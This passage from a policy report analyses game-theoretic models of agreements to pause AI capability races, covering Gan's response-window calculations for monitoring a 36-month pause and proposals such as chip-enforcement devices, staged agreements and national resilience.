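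More rounds can do harm when the result of one round carries over into the next, because each round is another chance to cripple the rival or be crippled. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the returns in a round don't depend on who was ahead before. But if the danger also accumulates, repetition makes racing less attractive. A 2 per cent risk of catastrophe in each round adds up to about 33 per cent over 20 rounds, so a government that would accept the risk of one round might well refuse the risk of all 20.

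Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a shared disaster of this kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote after Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In their model, two profit-seeking firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

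When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when they race, and safety research advances at half the speed of a race. If the risk from racing is constant, both firms prefer to keep to the pace of safety research once that risk exceeds about 5 per cent a year. If safety research advances at 80 per cent of racing speed, a risk of 2 per cent a year is enough.

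Patience favours restraint in this model because the disaster would deprive both firms of future gains. But if one side could secure those gains by cheating, patience may make it more likely to cheat. The effect of a breakthrough on an agreement therefore depends on whether governments expect it to end the game for everyone or only for the loser. Secrecy makes restraint harder in either case. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

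### The response window

If countries can't rely on later rounds, their agreement needs a way to undo a breach before it becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long the other side has to respond. In its scenario, two countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research, and the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader can keep its lead only if it discovers the breach and resumes its own research before the follower overtakes it.

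Gan uses C for mutual restraint, which this report calls R, and R for a race, which this report calls P. T and S mean the same in both. In Gan's model, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and the two expect to share control equally unless one breaks out successfully.

| Payoff | Outcome | Chance of survival × value − cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Secretly advancing without a timely answer | 80% × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
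| R | Both pause | 90% × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| P | Both race | 60% × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S | Pausing while the rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two countries can change it by paying for monitoring. Gan uses m for the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, and each country pays 27 × m in advance. If inspectors discover a breach in time, the victim restarts and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the victim would otherwise get only 0.6.

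If the response window is w months long, inspectors miss the breach with probability e^(−mw). A country will therefore comply if

R ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × P.

Solving for m gives a minimum of ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w, which with these payoffs is ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.0319. The most that either country will pay is its whole gain from cooperation, R − P = 1.5, which buys an m of 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The minimum reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

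The window starts at 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind, because the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, and that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts later therefore has the same amount of research to do but can do it faster.

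| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Minimum monitoring (m) | Payoff from cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries do better by racing, with a payoff of 1.0, than by paying for enough monitoring. The gap between their AI models is the same as on the first day, so comparing the models alone would not reveal this change.

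Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed. Doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after a warning, the agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The result is the same if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

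An agreement is harder to start and sustain when the rivals are more alike. If the follower gets only 41 per cent of its initial progress from the leader and does more of its own research, the agreement lasts 2.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper.

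If the two countries are equally capable, a secret programme is ahead from its first day, so whether an agreement is possible depends on how large a lead is decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, but if it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's own plan, in which the United States gains a lead of perhaps two years and then offers its rivals a deal. Gan calculates that a leader needs a lead of at least 11.6 months before an agreement can begin, if the follower has equal computing power and learns nothing from the leader. But a follower that expects to lose the race also gains less from cooperating. If a race would give the leader 60 per cent of strategic control instead of half, the agreement in the main example ends at month 2.9. Rivals would also have to let the United States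 build its lead.

All these dates come from illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. The general result that growing computing power shortens the time to respond depends much less on those choices than the specific date of month 18.9 does.

The monitoring in the example also provides little security. At the minimum level, inspectors would discover only 32 per cent of breaches in time, which is just enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A government that wanted to limit a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent would need an m of about 0.19 at the start of the pause. That would lower its payoff by 5.2 units, more than three times its gain from cooperation. Governments that care about worst cases may therefore refuse an agreement that passes Gan's test.

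Gan also has to assume that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The follower's breakout would fail if only that milestone matters, and if Fearon is right, even reaching it first might not be decisive. The model therefore shows how quickly a rival must respond if a lead of a certain size is decisive, but not whether any lead is.

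A more dangerous race can also weaken the agreement. When Gan replaces his milder risks with those from his simulation, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe at the start. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to restart the race is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible. The agreement can work from then until month 10.4, when the window becomes too short.

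### Keeping the window open

Scheduled reviews would let the two governments tighten their rules as the window shrinks. Inspections that take ten months to detect a breach are fast enough at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up. The governments could also agree on a shorter pause. If it lasted about 25 months, a follower that cheated after month 18.9 would not have time to overtake the leader before the leader restarted, though it could still narrow the gap.

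Reviews also carry a risk. If both governments expect the agreement to collapse at month 19, they have less to gain by keeping it at month 12, so it may collapse sooner. Expecting renewals to succeed would have the opposite effect. Gan examines each review date separately and does not model repeated renewals.

Limiting the growth of computing power deals with the cause directly. If neither country added chips and research methods stayed the same, the window would remain at 12 months, and each country would lose 0.86 units to monitoring, against a gain of 1.5. But at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods have the same effect as tripling the number of chips each year, while in Gan's example computing power quadruples. If methods kept improving at that rate, a freeze on chips alone would slow the shrinking of the window by only about a fifth. Both governments would also have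 to give up the economic benefits of new data centres, which Plan A tries to preserve.

Shared safety research looks like a better bargain. Gan considers a term that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In his example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have more to lose by cheating and will accept more monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The term still helps if checking the safety work adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring. Gan assumes that safety research does not speed up capability research and that a cheater gets no benefit from the shared work. If either assumption fails, the agreement may last no longer than it would without the term.

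States could also make a sudden breach physically harder by fitting AI chips with devices that enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that if the devices only report, either state can abandon the agreement quickly, but its rival can quickly do the same, so leaving first may bring little advantage. They consider enforcement safer if even a short breach could be decisive. The enforcing devices would have to resist attempts by the government that owns the chips to disable them, and they must not delay the victim's restart more than they delay the cheater's breakout.

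Dividing the agreement into stages helps less here than it did for missiles. The governments could begin by counting chips and testing inspection methods, when a breach would gain them little, but cheating in the last stage could still bring a decisive advantage. Suppose cheating has a 5 per cent chance of making one side's advantage permanent in the early stages and a 50 per cent chance in the last. Both governments can foresee that the last stage will fail, which weakens their reasons to keep the earlier ones. Staging helps if the early stages change the last one, for example by making monitoring cheaper or by giving each side time to protect its nuclear forces.

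This kind of protection does not need the rival's consent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever builds AGI first. A state that did this would lose less by being cheated, and its rival would gain less by cheating. If resilience lowered T in Gan's example from 3.2 to 2.8, the critical window would fall from 6.89 to about 3.3 months, and the agreement could last until too little of the pause remained for a breakout. But the state should not become so well protected that it would rather tolerate a breach than respond. If S rose above 1.0 while P stayed the same, its threat to restart would no longer be credible.
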